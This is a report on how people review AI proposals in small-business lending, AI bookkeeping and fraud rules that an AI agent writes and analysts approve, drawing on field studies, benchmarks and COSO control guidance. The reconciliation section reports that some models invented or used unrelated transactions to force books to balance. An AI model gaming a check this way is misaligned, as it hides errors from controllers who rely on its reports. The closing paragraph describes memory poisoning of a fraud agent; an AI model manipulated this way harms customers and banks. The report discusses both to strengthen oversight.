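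*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022) compares loan officers at a Chinese small-business lender with a machine learning model. The model was much better at using hard information, meaning documented figures such as income and cash flow. The officers used few of the useful figures and focused on conspicuous ones, such as a sudden jump in cash flow. But they treated those as red flags and asked questions about them, and so collected soft information, which comes from conversation and context and is hard to put into a table.

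In both the trade credit and car loan experiments, people competing for business took on more risk than the model would have.

### What officers add in small-business lending

The most detailed account of when overrides help comes from a licensed lender in Zhejiang, China. The company used human experts until 2020, then let an AI system decide alone until mid-2023. It brought people back after regulators capped its interest rates at 24%, which stopped the system from charging enough to cover high risks, and after competition pushed the company towards small businesses whose prospects were harder to judge from data. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved there in 2024.

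The company separates the AI's proposal from the human decision more clearly than most lenders do. Its AI system uses more than 20,000 variables to propose whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the customer officer, the employee who helped prepare the application. The loan officer makes the decision and must record the reasons, including anything learned in the meeting.

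On average, officers gave borrowers more generous terms than the AI proposed. They approved about 162,000 yuan per loan instead of 127,000, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and gave borrowers about 25 months to repay instead of 17. The researchers estimate that average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, compared with 12,109 if the company had followed the AI. The officers' contribution averaged only about 0.2% of the amount lent, and they made the result worse in about 43% of the loans.

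Nobody can observe what the AI's version of each loan would have earned. Chen and colleagues assumed that the borrower would have been equally likely to default on the AI's terms, and that a smaller credit line would have reduced the amount borrowed proportionally. Where the AI had proposed refusing the loan, they assumed that the money would have gone to other borrowers at the previous month's average rate. The results depend heavily on these assumptions, because officers had overridden a proposed refusal in about 61% of the loans.

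Most of the officers' gain came from lending larger amounts, which was fairly safe because nearly everyone repaid. The sample had too few true defaults for the researchers to study them. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company's debt collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates. Larger loans might be much less profitable in a country where borrowers can more easily avoid repaying.

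The variation in the officers' contribution matters more than the average. The last column of the table below gives the difference in that contribution between loans with and without each circumstance, in percentage points of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 13% | +0.5 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.4 |
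| Officer wrote unusually long comments | 25% | +0.4 |
| Officer noted the business's prospects | 14% | +0.2 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.2 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | 5% | −1.0 |
| Officer lagged behind colleagues in approvals | 41% | −0.7 |
| Customer officer worked in a remote area | 13% | −0.6 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.5 |
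| Officer asked for data the AI had already processed | 18% | −0.5 |
| Officer decided on a working day near a holiday | 5% | −0.4 |
| Officer decided at a peak hour | 26% | −0.2 |

The first five rows concern soft information, such as facts an officer supplies that change what the numbers mean. One officer noted that a borrower's son strongly supported the family business and might help repay the loan. Another learned that a worrying rise in debt came from renovating the family home, and that the work was finished.

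The next three rows concern incentives. Officers may be more lenient with people from their hometown. They also have trouble supervising customer officers in distant provinces, who may make an application look stronger than it is. The company deliberately created pressure to keep up with colleagues by putting a large screen in the meeting room that showed everyone's approvals in real time. Each of these three factors was associated with a loss several times the size of the officers' average contribution.

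The remaining rows concern the officers' own limits. Chen and colleagues attribute the peak-hour and holiday results to fatigue, and the losses on borrowers with several loans to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better. One officer told them, "we have better judgement than the model". But overconfidence may not fully explain these losses, because interacting debts are the sort of complexity on which the car underwriters also fell behind.

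The researchers' other sign of algorithm aversion is more doubtful. It counts officers who asked to see documents that the AI had already processed, such as a business permit or financial statements. Asking for them is close to verification, and the conscientious officer in the van loan example would count as averse for opening the bank statements. Officers may also ask for documents mainly when a case already looks troubled. When the researchers included all the circumstances in one calculation, this effect was no longer statistically significant. The study gives little reason to stop officers from asking for the documents.

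On 1 July 2024, the company began evaluating officers equally on the default rate of their recent loans and the number of approvals. It had previously given loan quality no explicit weight. In the second half of the year, officers gained more from what they learned about business prospects and family support, and the losses linked to hometown ties and remote areas faded. Losses linked to peer pressure and algorithm aversion grew, and signs of fatigue appeared for the first time.

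The study compared two half-years without a control group, and the company separated its lending and sales departments at about the same time. Still, the pattern is believable. Officers held responsible for bad loans ask better questions, but they also trust their own judgement when the model's is better.

### Disagreeing at the right moment

Anyone who often disagrees with a good model will usually be wrong to do so, so the useful skill is knowing when to disagree. *The Power of Disagreement* reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University and colleagues, in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. Its four conditions varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. The joint decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone, by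 amounts that varied across the conditions.

The researchers encouraged evaluators to disagree with the algorithm through what the screen showed, although the title suggests that someone told them to argue with it. Arizona State University's article describes loan officers who were "encouraged to critically evaluate" the algorithm's recommendations. When the interviewer in the university's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* asks how the researchers encouraged disagreement, Lu answers that they varied whether evaluators could see the algorithm's main explanatory signals. The slider's invitation to use "your expertise and private information" comes closer to a written prompt to disagree.

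Showing evaluators the algorithm's rationale made their overrides more selective and more often right, but not much more frequent. The cue that helped was what Lu calls self-contradiction, where the factors the algorithm highlights conflict with each other or with the case. For example, a system might propose refusing a shopkeeper a loan mainly for unstable income while also listing three years of steady deposits as a strength. Evaluators who notice the conflict have something specific to investigate, and a specific reason to record if they still decide to override.

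Evaluators who simply weighed things differently from the algorithm disagreed with it more, but this did not improve the joint decision, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. The gains came from a fairly small set of cases in which the algorithm was wrong. In these cases, evaluators mainly approved good applicants whom it would have refused, without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who later defaulted.

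An override quota would therefore be a mistake. If a bank told each officer to overturn 5% of proposals, officers would overturn them to meet the quota rather than because they had a reason to disagree.

Lu and Zhang (2024), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, studied AI explanations in a related two-stage experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Loan officers saw either 12 common facts about an applicant or about 70, and the additional facts included alcohol purchases, phone use, spending on online games, and visits to hospitals and shopping centres. Arizona State University's *Better together* (2025) reports that, with the larger set, 10.6% of loans defaulted when officers decided alone, 5.2% when the AI decided alone, and 3.1% when officers decided with the AI and an explanation of its reasoning.

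Those default rates cover only approved loans, so a team that refuses more applicants will tend to look better even if many of the people it refused would have repaid. *The Power of Disagreement* is stronger on this point because it also counts wrongful refusals.

The microloan experiment also revealed a bias that a default rate would not show. The AI relied heavily on online gaming to judge creditworthiness, which introduced a gender bias because men are more likely than women to play. An officer who sees only a credit score cannot tell that gaming contributed to it, but officers who saw the AI's explanations tended to reduce the bias.

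### Showing officers less

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, took the opposite approach and gave officers less of the model's output. They recruited 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors to judge simplified versions of real applications, and paid them a $0.10 bonus for each correct decision. Participants saw no AI signal, the AI's exact score, or only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

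Removing information can help because people often give a score the wrong weight. Suppose a model puts the chance of repayment at 58%, and approving is right whenever the chance exceeds 50%. An officer who half trusts the model might mentally lower 58% to 48% and refuse, but would still approve at 90% after a discount. If the screen shows only "above 50%", the officer cannot tell the two cases apart and approves both. The message groups scores the officer would have misjudged with scores the officer would have judged correctly.

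Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that when a designer doesn't know what the officer privately believes about each case, the best single threshold is approximately the point at which someone with only the AI's score would switch from refusing to approving. That point was 50% in their experiment. Officers with the 50% signal were right 4 percentage points more often than those who saw the exact score and 6 points more often than those with no AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the score.

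The design left officers little to contribute, because the AI had already taken into account everything useful in the applications. The best policy in such a setting is to follow the model. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap to an ideal decision-maker, so these officers still did about 6 points worse than if they had always followed the model. In Zhejiang, where officers spoke to borrowers, always following the model would have meant ignoring the family support and the finished renovation.

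Showing the model's reasons helps reviewers who have evidence the model lacks, because they can see where to apply it. If they have no such evidence, showing only a yes or no limits the harm a review can do, though the review may then not be worth paying for. A lender that shows only "above 50%" will also struggle to argue that its officers understand the system's logic, as the British regulator's draft guidance expects.

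Officers differed widely in how they responded to the signals. Less experienced officers did worse without the AI and gained more from it. Men gained nearly four times as much as women, though their unaided accuracy was similar. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that setting each officer's threshold from their past decisions would add another 2.5 points on average. They registered a follow-up experiment, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, to test these personal thresholds on loan underwriters.

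### Good advice and persuasive advice

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, separately measured whether a bank's advice was right and whether customers took it. They worked with a large German savings bank that was considering offering customers personal loans as an investment. In 2021 they trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans to predict default from seven facts, such as the amount, the interest rate and the borrower's income. It predicted correctly for 73% of the loans it had not been trained on.

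Twenty-seven experienced bankers then each assessed ten loans, first alone and again after seeing the AI's risk rating. The researchers paid them for accuracy and withheld the AI's recommendation on whether to invest, so that the bankers had to decide for themselves. The bankers had the final say, and their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases. The bankers were right 3 percentage points less often than the AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

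The paper concludes that the bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice. That is slightly too strong, because with 27 bankers the published figures are roughly compatible with anything from 8 points worse to 2 points better than the AI alone. The bankers also had only the seven facts that the AI had, so, like Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists, they had no soft information to add.

In the second stage, 130 customers visiting two branches each received €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. They chose once without advice and once with it. The researchers randomly assigned customers to be told that the advice came from an AI, a banker working with an AI, or a banker. The last two groups received the same advice, but nobody mentioned the AI to the third group.

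Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. On four of the loans, the AI and the banker-AI team gave identical advice, yet customers followed it 79% of the time with a banker involved and 68% without, so the content of the advice cannot explain the gap. Leaving out the AI's role made no significant difference. The effect was larger for riskier investments. A further online experiment suggested that people felt more comfortable with a human adviser but did not believe the advice was better.

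Customers who followed more of the advice earned more because seven of the ten recommendations were right. But a banker's involvement would have made bad advice more persuasive too. A bank could double its customers' uptake of AI advice by adding an adviser's photograph to it, without learning whether the adviser catches the AI's mistakes. When a bank reports that clients like having a human involved, its board should also ask how often that human was right to change the advice.

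### From scoring models to language models

The systems in the finished experiments were neural networks, boosted decision trees and similar models that turn a table of facts about a borrower into a score, a risk rating or a set of loan terms. None of these experiments gave loan officers or advisers a large language model. The car lender's system dates from 2013.

*Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025), a trial registered in July 2025, comes closer to current practice. It trains general-purpose AI models on a bank's past lending data and gives a random selection of loan officers access to the resulting assistant, which they can ask for advice. The trial is designed to compare these officers with unassisted officers and with the assistant alone, and to test whether they follow the assistant's advice in situations where it is more accurate.

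The findings on incentives should carry over most easily, because they concern the officer's pay and workload, whatever software makes the proposal. An officer who is short of an approval target may look for reasons to override a refusal, and a language model can help write them up. The sizes of the effects depend on how good the model was, what the officer knew and how easily the lender recovered its money, so these percentages are not a reliable basis for another bank's business case.

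Lu's finding about self-contradiction may be weaker for language models. A scoring model's main factors usually come from the calculation that produced the score, so a clash between them can expose a real fault. A language model's explanation is more text from the same system, and it can read smoothly whether or not the conclusion is sound. An officer who has learned to look for awkward combinations of factors may find none in a language model's explanation of a loan that will fail. The check then has to rely on the bank statements and the call to the borrower's largest customer.

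The officers' advantage in soft information is probably shrinking too. Chen and colleagues used a small language model to sort the Zhejiang officers' comments by topic, so software can already read soft information once someone has written it down. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that AI can also process video of an interview. As early as 2019, in the trade credit experiment, a customer's social media account was enough to erase the benefit of human discretion. The officer's remaining advantage is mostly in gathering information that no one has recorded yet, such as by thinking to ask about the son or knowing which acquaintance will answer honestly.

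## Bookkeeping software that proposes ledger entries

A lender can eventually learn from defaults whether an officer was right to overrule the model, but a payment booked to the wrong account may never be discovered. There are also far more ledger entries than loans, so nobody can spend 30 minutes on each one, as the officers in Zhejiang did with each borrower.

### One payment, from bank feed to closed month

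On 27 March, a bakery pays £2,340 to a catering equipment company. A bank feed copies the transaction from the bank account into the bakery's accounting software. The AI proposes booking it as "repairs and maintenance", with a confidence score of 91%, meaning the proposal is supposedly 91% likely to be right. The bakery's last three payments to this company were for repairs. The accountant opens the invoice, sees that this one is for a new mixer, changes the account to "equipment", and then posts the entry to the general ledger, the full record of the bakery's transactions.

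A repair counts as a cost immediately, but the bakery spreads the price of a mixer over the five years it expects to use it, which comes to £39 a month. Uncorrected, the AI's entry would have made March's profit £2,301 too low.

Posting turns the proposal into a decision, though the accountant can still reverse the entry the next day. In early April the controller, the manager responsible for the books, compares the ledger with the bank statement, adds accruals (costs the bakery has incurred but not yet been billed for), looks into anything odd, and closes the month. Closing is a separate decision that locks the entries, and the owner, the bank and the tax adviser then start to rely on the figures.

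If the bakery lets the software post every entry that scores above 90%, the software will post the mixer to repairs before anyone has checked the entry. Whoever set the threshold made that decision, and the month-end review is the last good chance to catch the mistake.

### Faster closes and finer ledgers

The fullest evidence on this kind of software comes from *Generative AI in Financial Reporting* (*Journal of Accounting Research*, 2026), by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. The paper describes a product for accounting firms that classifies transactions, records accruals and reconciles accounts. Choi and Xie surveyed 277 accountants, analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms, and ran a randomised pilot.

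About 38% of accountants had made AI tools part of their work, up from 23% a year earlier, according to Resourceful Finance Pro's *AI in Accounting*. Only around 10% used them daily. Another 10% had never tried them, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post by an economist, quotes the main results. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who did not, and logged more billable hours. Extensive users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, and spent more time on client communication and quality checks. AI use was also associated with more detailed ledgers, with transactions sorted into 12% more accounts. Accountants who used AI closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner.

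A close that is 7.5 days faster still takes about two weeks, because the average close took two weeks plus 7.6 days. The blog post gives the change as a fall from 21.6 days to 14.1, or 35%.

All four results are correlations. Choi and Xie acknowledge in their trial registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), that the accounting firms chose for themselves whether to use AI. A well-run practice with tidy clients may both adopt new software early and close its books early. An accountant with many small clients has more reason to automate than one with three large ones, which could explain part of the 55%. Almost all the surveyed accountants outside the partner firm used its software, so they are not representative of the profession.

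The two measures of quality are also indirect. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*, gives the example of splitting payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals. This split helps a reader of the accounts if the items under "meals" are meals, but the number of accounts is the same even if they are misclassified. Similarly, a faster close may result from less drudgery or from less checking.

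The pilot addresses self-selection because its registered design assigned accountants by coin flip, with 50 due to work with AI and 50 without. Those with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately, which is good evidence that the software helps, at least on average, with entries like the bakery's. The pilot does not show that AI caused the extra clients or the faster close.

A second registered experiment, *The use of AI in accounting tasks*, varies the task and whether accounting professionals have access to AI, because earlier research found that AI improves performance on some tasks and harms it on others. Its planned end date was May 2026.

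### Who corrects the software

The product in Choi and Xie's study attaches confidence scores to its proposals. Experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low. Murray reports that juniors more often accepted proposals that the software had flagged as uncertain, and gained less from the software as a result.

According to a passage of the paper quoted by CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, less experienced accountants may also "under-utilize the AI's suggestions". If so, juniors can have both a lower catch rate and a higher false override rate than their seniors. Telling them to be more sceptical would then only replace missed errors with false overrides. They need to know which proposals to doubt, and for the mixer that means knowing that equipment and repairs follow different rules.

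More experienced accountants also used the AI for different tasks. According to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI*, one standard deviation more experience was associated with 6% more use of AI for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals. That seems a sensible division of labour, because a payment to categorise is already on the screen, while an accrual depends on knowing that a bill is missing.

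The finding about seniors compares them only with juniors, so it doesn't show that they review AI proposals well enough. According to MIT Sloan, Choi and Xie also found that accountants still tended to follow the AI when it proposed diverging categories for an uncertain transaction. In the survey, 62% said they worried about AI errors, but this general worry evidently does not make people check the invoice.

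A firm could act on these results fairly cheaply by sending low-scoring entries to its experienced staff. Many practices probably give them to juniors by default, because transaction coding is traditionally junior work. However, juniors who see only the easy entries may never learn to judge the hard ones.

### When a confidence score is worth following

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so that entries scored 90% are right about 90% of the time. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 entries in a month and scores 600 of them at 95%, 300 at 80% and 100 at 60%. The firm posts the 600 scored at 95% without reading them, and accountants check the other 400. The invented figures below show how many entries are wrong under three assumptions about the same scores.

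| Score on screen | Entries | Wrong if calibrated | Wrong if overconfident | Wrong if underconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (posted unread) | 600 | 30 | 90 | 6 |
| 80% (checked) | 300 | 60 | 90 | 9 |
| 60% (checked) | 100 | 40 | 50 | 10 |

If the scores are calibrated, the controller can expect about 30 errors among the unread entries and decide whether the firm can accept that many. If the scores are overconfident, there are 90 errors, but the screen looks the same. If they are underconfident, accountants waste time reading 400 entries to find 19 errors, and they learn that flagged entries are usually fine.

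In all three cases the lower-scored entries are wrong more often, so it still makes sense to check those first. But without calibration, the firm has no way of knowing at what score it can stop checking. Calibration alone isn't enough. Software that scores every entry at 87% and gets 87% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which invoices to open.

An AI tool's confidence scores can understate its accuracy. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit tool that reads balances, minimum payments and dates from account statements. The tool's average confidence was 0.78, although it made only isolated mistakes. The paper presents this as deliberate caution that leaves room for professional judgement. But an audit team that reviewed everything below 0.80 would probably spend most of its time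 confirming correct readings.

A firm can test calibration by drawing, say, 100 entries from the 95% group and having an experienced accountant code them from the invoices without seeing the AI's proposals. About five disagreements would fit the score, and fifteen would be a clear warning. Hiding the proposals is essential. If the firm instead counts how many entries its accountants left unchanged, any error that a junior accepted will count as correct, and the scores could appear calibrated because nobody was checking the proposals.

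The score also does not reflect the amount. At 95% confidence, the expected error is 60p on a £12 taxi fare and £2,000 on a £40,000 machine. Using the same threshold for both makes little sense, and neither does using the same threshold for a routine bill and a new supplier's first invoice.

### Evidence that someone reviewed the entry

Most listed American companies use a 2013 framework as their reference point for internal controls. It comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five accounting, finance and audit associations. The framework has not changed, but on 23 February 2026 COSO released guidance on applying it to generative AI, as Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* notes. KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes such guidance from COSO's frameworks, which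 go through a formal process and set authoritative expectations.

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) tells companies to treat AI outputs as "claims requiring validation". How much evidence a company must keep depends on whether it relies on the AI. For example, a company relies on the AI if software matches entries to supporting documents and a manager approves them using only the software's output. The company then needs to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples, show how it resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. If the person responsible independently repeats the match on all or a sample of the items, COSO doesn't count this as reliance and may expect less evidence.

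The category for samples is a little generous, because a company that re-performs 50 of 5,000 matches still relies on the AI for the other 4,950, unless the sample is good enough to support a conclusion about all 5,000. A company that uses a confidence threshold plainly relies on the AI for the entries that nobody opens.

For the bakery's mixer, a usable record of the review would contain the following.

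| Record | Example | What a controller or auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source document | Invoice for one mixer, £2,340 | Whether the account is right, without relying on the AI |
| Proposal as made | "Repairs and maintenance", 91%, with the model version | How often the software is wrong, and whether its scores are calibrated |
| Change and reason | Moved to "equipment": new mixer, not a repair | Whether reviewers catch errors or create them |
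| Reviewer | The accountant's own login | Whether that person had the authority and the skill |
| Time | 28 March, 10:42 | Whether the review came before posting and before the close |

The original proposal is the record firms are most likely to lose, because software can overwrite it with the correction. The ledger then shows the correct entry but no trace of the AI's error, so the controller cannot later calculate a catch rate. COSO recommends keeping prompts, inputs, outputs, sources, versions and confidence scores, and attaching the reason for each override to the transaction. It also warns against creating so much paperwork that the company loses the efficiency it bought the software for.

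Some designs have part of this record built in. The accounting assistant in *AccountAgent* (2026) logs every action, who or what took it, and when, and its access rules enforce segregation of duties. It also leaves calculations to conventional software, so that the language model cannot make up a figure.

The link to the source document needs checking too. *FinBalance* (2026), a test in which models turn sets of business documents into ledger entries, found that 52% of entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. Explicit instructions to cite carefully reduced that share by only 1.4 percentage points. These errors are easy to miss because an accountant may reasonably assume that a correct amount and the invoice linked to it belong together. In that test, the only way to find them would have been to open the linked documents.

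COSO's example of unattended posting is a reconciliation agent that posts an entry only when its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. All other entries go to a person, with enough context to review them. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, a logged reason and a fresh sample afterwards. These rules are stricter than most firms would apply to a software setting, but lowering the threshold from 95% to 85% can let the agent post thousands of entries that someone would previously have read.

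Audit regulators mostly reach the same conclusion through older rules. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of any company-produced information they use as evidence, or to test the controls over its accuracy and completeness. Its standard for auditing internal controls also says that asking people about a control is not enough to conclude that it works. A controller's assurance that "the team reviews everything the AI posts" therefore needs records to support it. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council's 2025 guidance on AI covers the tools that auditors themselves use.

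External auditors cannot open every invoice either. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) evaluates software that ranks ledger entries by how anomalous they look, so that auditors with limited time can review the top-ranked entries. It uses anonymised German ledgers with planted anomalies, and its measures reflect real audit risk only where auditors match their risks to the planted types. Such rankings are likely to have particular trouble with AI bookkeeping errors, because these can be consistent. If the software books every mixer, oven and fridge as a repair, none of those entries looks unusual beside the others.

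### Whether AI can close the books alone

In 2025, the AI company Penrose published AccountingBench, a test in which language models had to close the books of a real software company. Penrose compared their work with a human accountant's. The test used a year of the company's data, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. Penrose reported that the best models stayed close to the accountant's figures in the first months, then diverged as early mistakes carried forward.

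Models have since improved a great deal. The software company DualEntry tested 19 of them on 101 separate accounting tasks, and Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports a top accuracy of 77.3%. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) describes a later round, in which the best model scored below 85%. DualEntry sells accounting systems with built-in controls, so it benefits if general-purpose models appear useful but in need of controls.

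The most informative recent test, and a more demanding one, is *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026). Forty-two accounting experts helped create ten fictional companies, each frozen at a month-end close, with contradictions deliberately hidden in the files and 160 tasks to complete. A typical task requires a model to find and read about seven documents. Nine models attempted every task eight times.

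The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria. Across eight attempts at each task, the highest share of tasks that any model answered completely correctly at least once was 21.5%, and the highest share answered correctly all eight times was 2.6%. For 58% of the tasks, no model ever gave a completely correct answer. The 2.6% figure matters most to a controller, because a real close happens once and nobody knows in advance whether that attempt will be correct.

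These scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary bookkeeping. Benchek and colleagues chose tasks on which three earlier models had done badly, and the models could not ask questions, which staff accountants do all the time. The results also date from July 2026. Still, companies pay controllers to notice contradictions like the ones hidden in these tasks.

None of the 74 poor attempts by the three best models failed because of a problem using the software. Errors of reasoning made up between 59% and 79% of each model's failures. In one, Claude Fable 5 found the right document but misjudged who had the authority to decide. It released a restricted donation of $15,000 because it treated a programme director's report as the donor's written permission.

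COSO suggests comparing the outputs of independent models as one form of validation. Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they can make the same mistake, as different models sometimes did in the test. Two reported the floor area of one new lease as the company's total, and two posted the same wrong cost variance from the same source.

### Why a reconciled ledger can still be wrong

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same thing, such as the ledger's cash account and the bank statement, and explaining any difference. It has been a standard check on human bookkeepers for centuries. It is weaker against an AI that can post entries, because a model with the goal of making two totals agree can add an entry for whatever amount is missing.

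According to Penrose, some models in AccountingBench that could not make a month reconcile used unrelated or invented transactions to cover the difference. Such a forced entry does more damage than an ordinary mistake because it removes the unexplained difference, which was the controller's sign that something was wrong.

Books that contain errors can also reconcile without any forcing. The bakery's mixer reduces cash by £2,340 whether it is recorded as repairs or equipment, so the bank reconciliation passes. In an example from Benchek and colleagues, a law firm pays certain costs for clients and should record them as an asset until it recovers them, but it had booked $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense. The model compared the firm's list of such costs with the ledger account, found zero in both, and concluded that the ledger needed no adjustment. The two records agreed because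 the fees were missing from both. The model had not opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the fees.

An omitted entry is even harder to catch, because there is no proposal to review and no confidence score. COSO describes an accounting team whose AI accrued expenses from past invoice patterns. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the AI stopped recording the monthly cost. The team found the gap at month-end by comparing actual expenses with expected ones, and the close ran late. It then added alerts for changed billing patterns, had a controller review the accrual rules at each close, and required someone to investigate variances above set limits.

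*FinBalance* scores the balance sheet that a model reports separately from the one that conventional software calculates from the model's entries, because a model may write correct entries but add them up wrongly. A controller should therefore have ordinary accounting software calculate the totals, and should never accept a balance that only the AI has stated.

Reconciliation is still useful for finding missing or duplicated payments if the bank's figures come directly from the bank and the AI cannot post an entry to close a difference. The software can propose such an entry, but a person should see the original difference and the supporting document before accepting it. If an AI has already been posting its own adjustments, the controller can start by reviewing every entry made between the first failed reconciliation and the one that passed.

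## Fraud rules written by an AI agent and approved by analysts

When a fraud analyst approves a blocking rule, it applies to every card payment that matches it, without anyone looking at the payment. That decision affects far more than an accountant's decision to move the bakery's mixer to another account, which changes a single ledger entry. Banks relied on such rules long before AI agents could write them, because nobody can examine millions of card payments a day by hand.

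The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published the consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 10 June 2026. The report describes a large international bank that was already monitoring more than 80 million signals a day from transactions, card payments and digital banking. The bank's data science and engineering teams then took three months to build an AI agent that looks for new fraud patterns, assesses how serious they are and proposes rules to stop them. No new rule takes effect until the bank's fraud analysts have checked and approved it.

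The agent proposes a rule, and the analysts decide whether to approve it. Once they approve it, the bank's systems apply it to customers automatically.

### What the bank's results leave open

The agent has helped develop or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. It also helped reduce fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with a year earlier.

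The first figure includes any rule the agent helped to update, even if the agent only moved a threshold. The second comes from comparing two half-years without a control group. The bank also sends customers thousands of fraud warnings a day through its app, and criminals change their methods, so the agent may be responsible for only part of the reduction in losses. The FSB appropriately says only that the agent "helped reduce" them.

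Even if the agent caused the whole fall in losses, readers could learn almost nothing about the approval step from the figures, because losses might have fallen just as much if the analysts had approved every proposal unread. The case study does not give the number of proposals that analysts rejected or changed, so readers cannot calculate a catch rate or a false override rate.

Fraud losses are also a poor measure of this kind of review. Many bad fraud rules are too broad and block honest customers along with criminals. Approving such a rule reduces fraud losses, but it harms the customers whose cards are declined at checkout, and the case study doesn't report how many there were.

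### One approval, thousands of payments

When an analyst wrongly approves a fraud rule, the mistake affects every payment that matches the rule until somebody notices, whereas a manager who wrongly releases a supplier payment affects only that payment. Wrongly rejecting a rule also does harm, because the bank lets through the fraud that the rule would have stopped.

The two reviewers also need different evidence. Someone checking a single payment can ask the cardholder about it. The fraud analyst has to use past data and some statistics to estimate how many fraudulent and how many genuine payments a rule will match, because most of the people it will affect have not yet tried to pay.

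Time per case was strong evidence against Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds per claim when they were supposed to be judging individual patients. It is a bad test for analysts who approve fraud rules, because their job is to examine the rule. An analyst who spends two hours on a rule that blocks 9,100 payments in a year has spent about 0.8 seconds per payment, less than the doctors spent per claim, but may still have reviewed the rule properly.

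Although analysts approve the rule, no human takes part when it blocks a particular customer. Under the British regulator's draft guidance, designing a system does not count as involvement in its later decisions, and approving a rule in advance seems similar. Whether the legal safeguards for automated decisions then apply depends on how seriously the block affects the customer. Refusing a gift card probably would not be serious enough, but freezing an account on the day the rent is due might be.

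### Testing a rule on past payments

Suppose the agent finds, in four weeks of payments, that criminals test stolen card numbers with an online payment of less than £2 and then buy gift cards. It proposes blocking any online gift-card purchase of more than £100 within 30 minutes of such a payment, and reports how well the rule would have worked in those same four weeks.

The analyst first leaves out the payments that existing rules would have stopped anyway, because stopping them is not a benefit of the new rule. The analyst then runs the proposed rule on the following four weeks, which the agent had not seen. Next, the analyst adds a condition that the purchase must come from a device the customer has never used, and runs the rule again. In these invented figures, each fraud costs the bank £220 and each wrongful block £15 in phone calls and lost fees.

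| Over four weeks | Agent's rule, weeks it studied | Agent's rule, later weeks | Narrowed rule, later weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra payments blocked | 2,600 | 2,300 | 700 |
| Fraudulent | 800 | 400 | 340 |
| Genuine | 1,800 | 1,900 | 360 |
| Share of blocks that were right | 31% | 17% | 49% |
| Fraud prevented | £176,000 | £88,000 | £74,800 |
| Cost of wrongful blocks | £27,000 | £28,500 | £5,400 |
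| Net benefit | £149,000 | £59,500 | £69,400 |

The agent's rule catches half as many frauds in the later weeks. Criminals may have changed tactics, or the rule may fit chance patterns in the weeks of data the agent used to find it. The FSB lists this second problem, overfitting, among the things to check during development. An analyst who accepts the agent's own test has not verified the rule.

Narrowing the rule lets through 60 more frauds but spares 1,540 customers a wrongful block. That is worthwhile if each wrongful block costs the bank more than about £8.57, so the analyst doesn't have to defend the exact figure of £15. But a bank that judged its analysts only on fraud losses would conclude that this analyst had cost it £13,200.

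The results in the last column are also slightly too favourable, because the analyst chose the extra condition after looking at those weeks. A sensible next step is to have the rule flag live payments for a fortnight without stopping them.

Past data can mislead in other ways. Customers may take weeks to notice and report a fraud, so the most recent data understates how much fraud occurred. Older payments have more reliable labels but reflect older fraud methods. A test on February's payments can't show how many people buy gift cards in December.

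The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes memory poisoning, in which an attacker feeds malicious data to an agent to shape its behaviour over time. A fraud agent is inherently exposed to a crude version of this because it learns partly from payments made by criminals. They could try to make a pattern look harmless before exploiting it, or provoke a rule so broad that the bank has to withdraw it.

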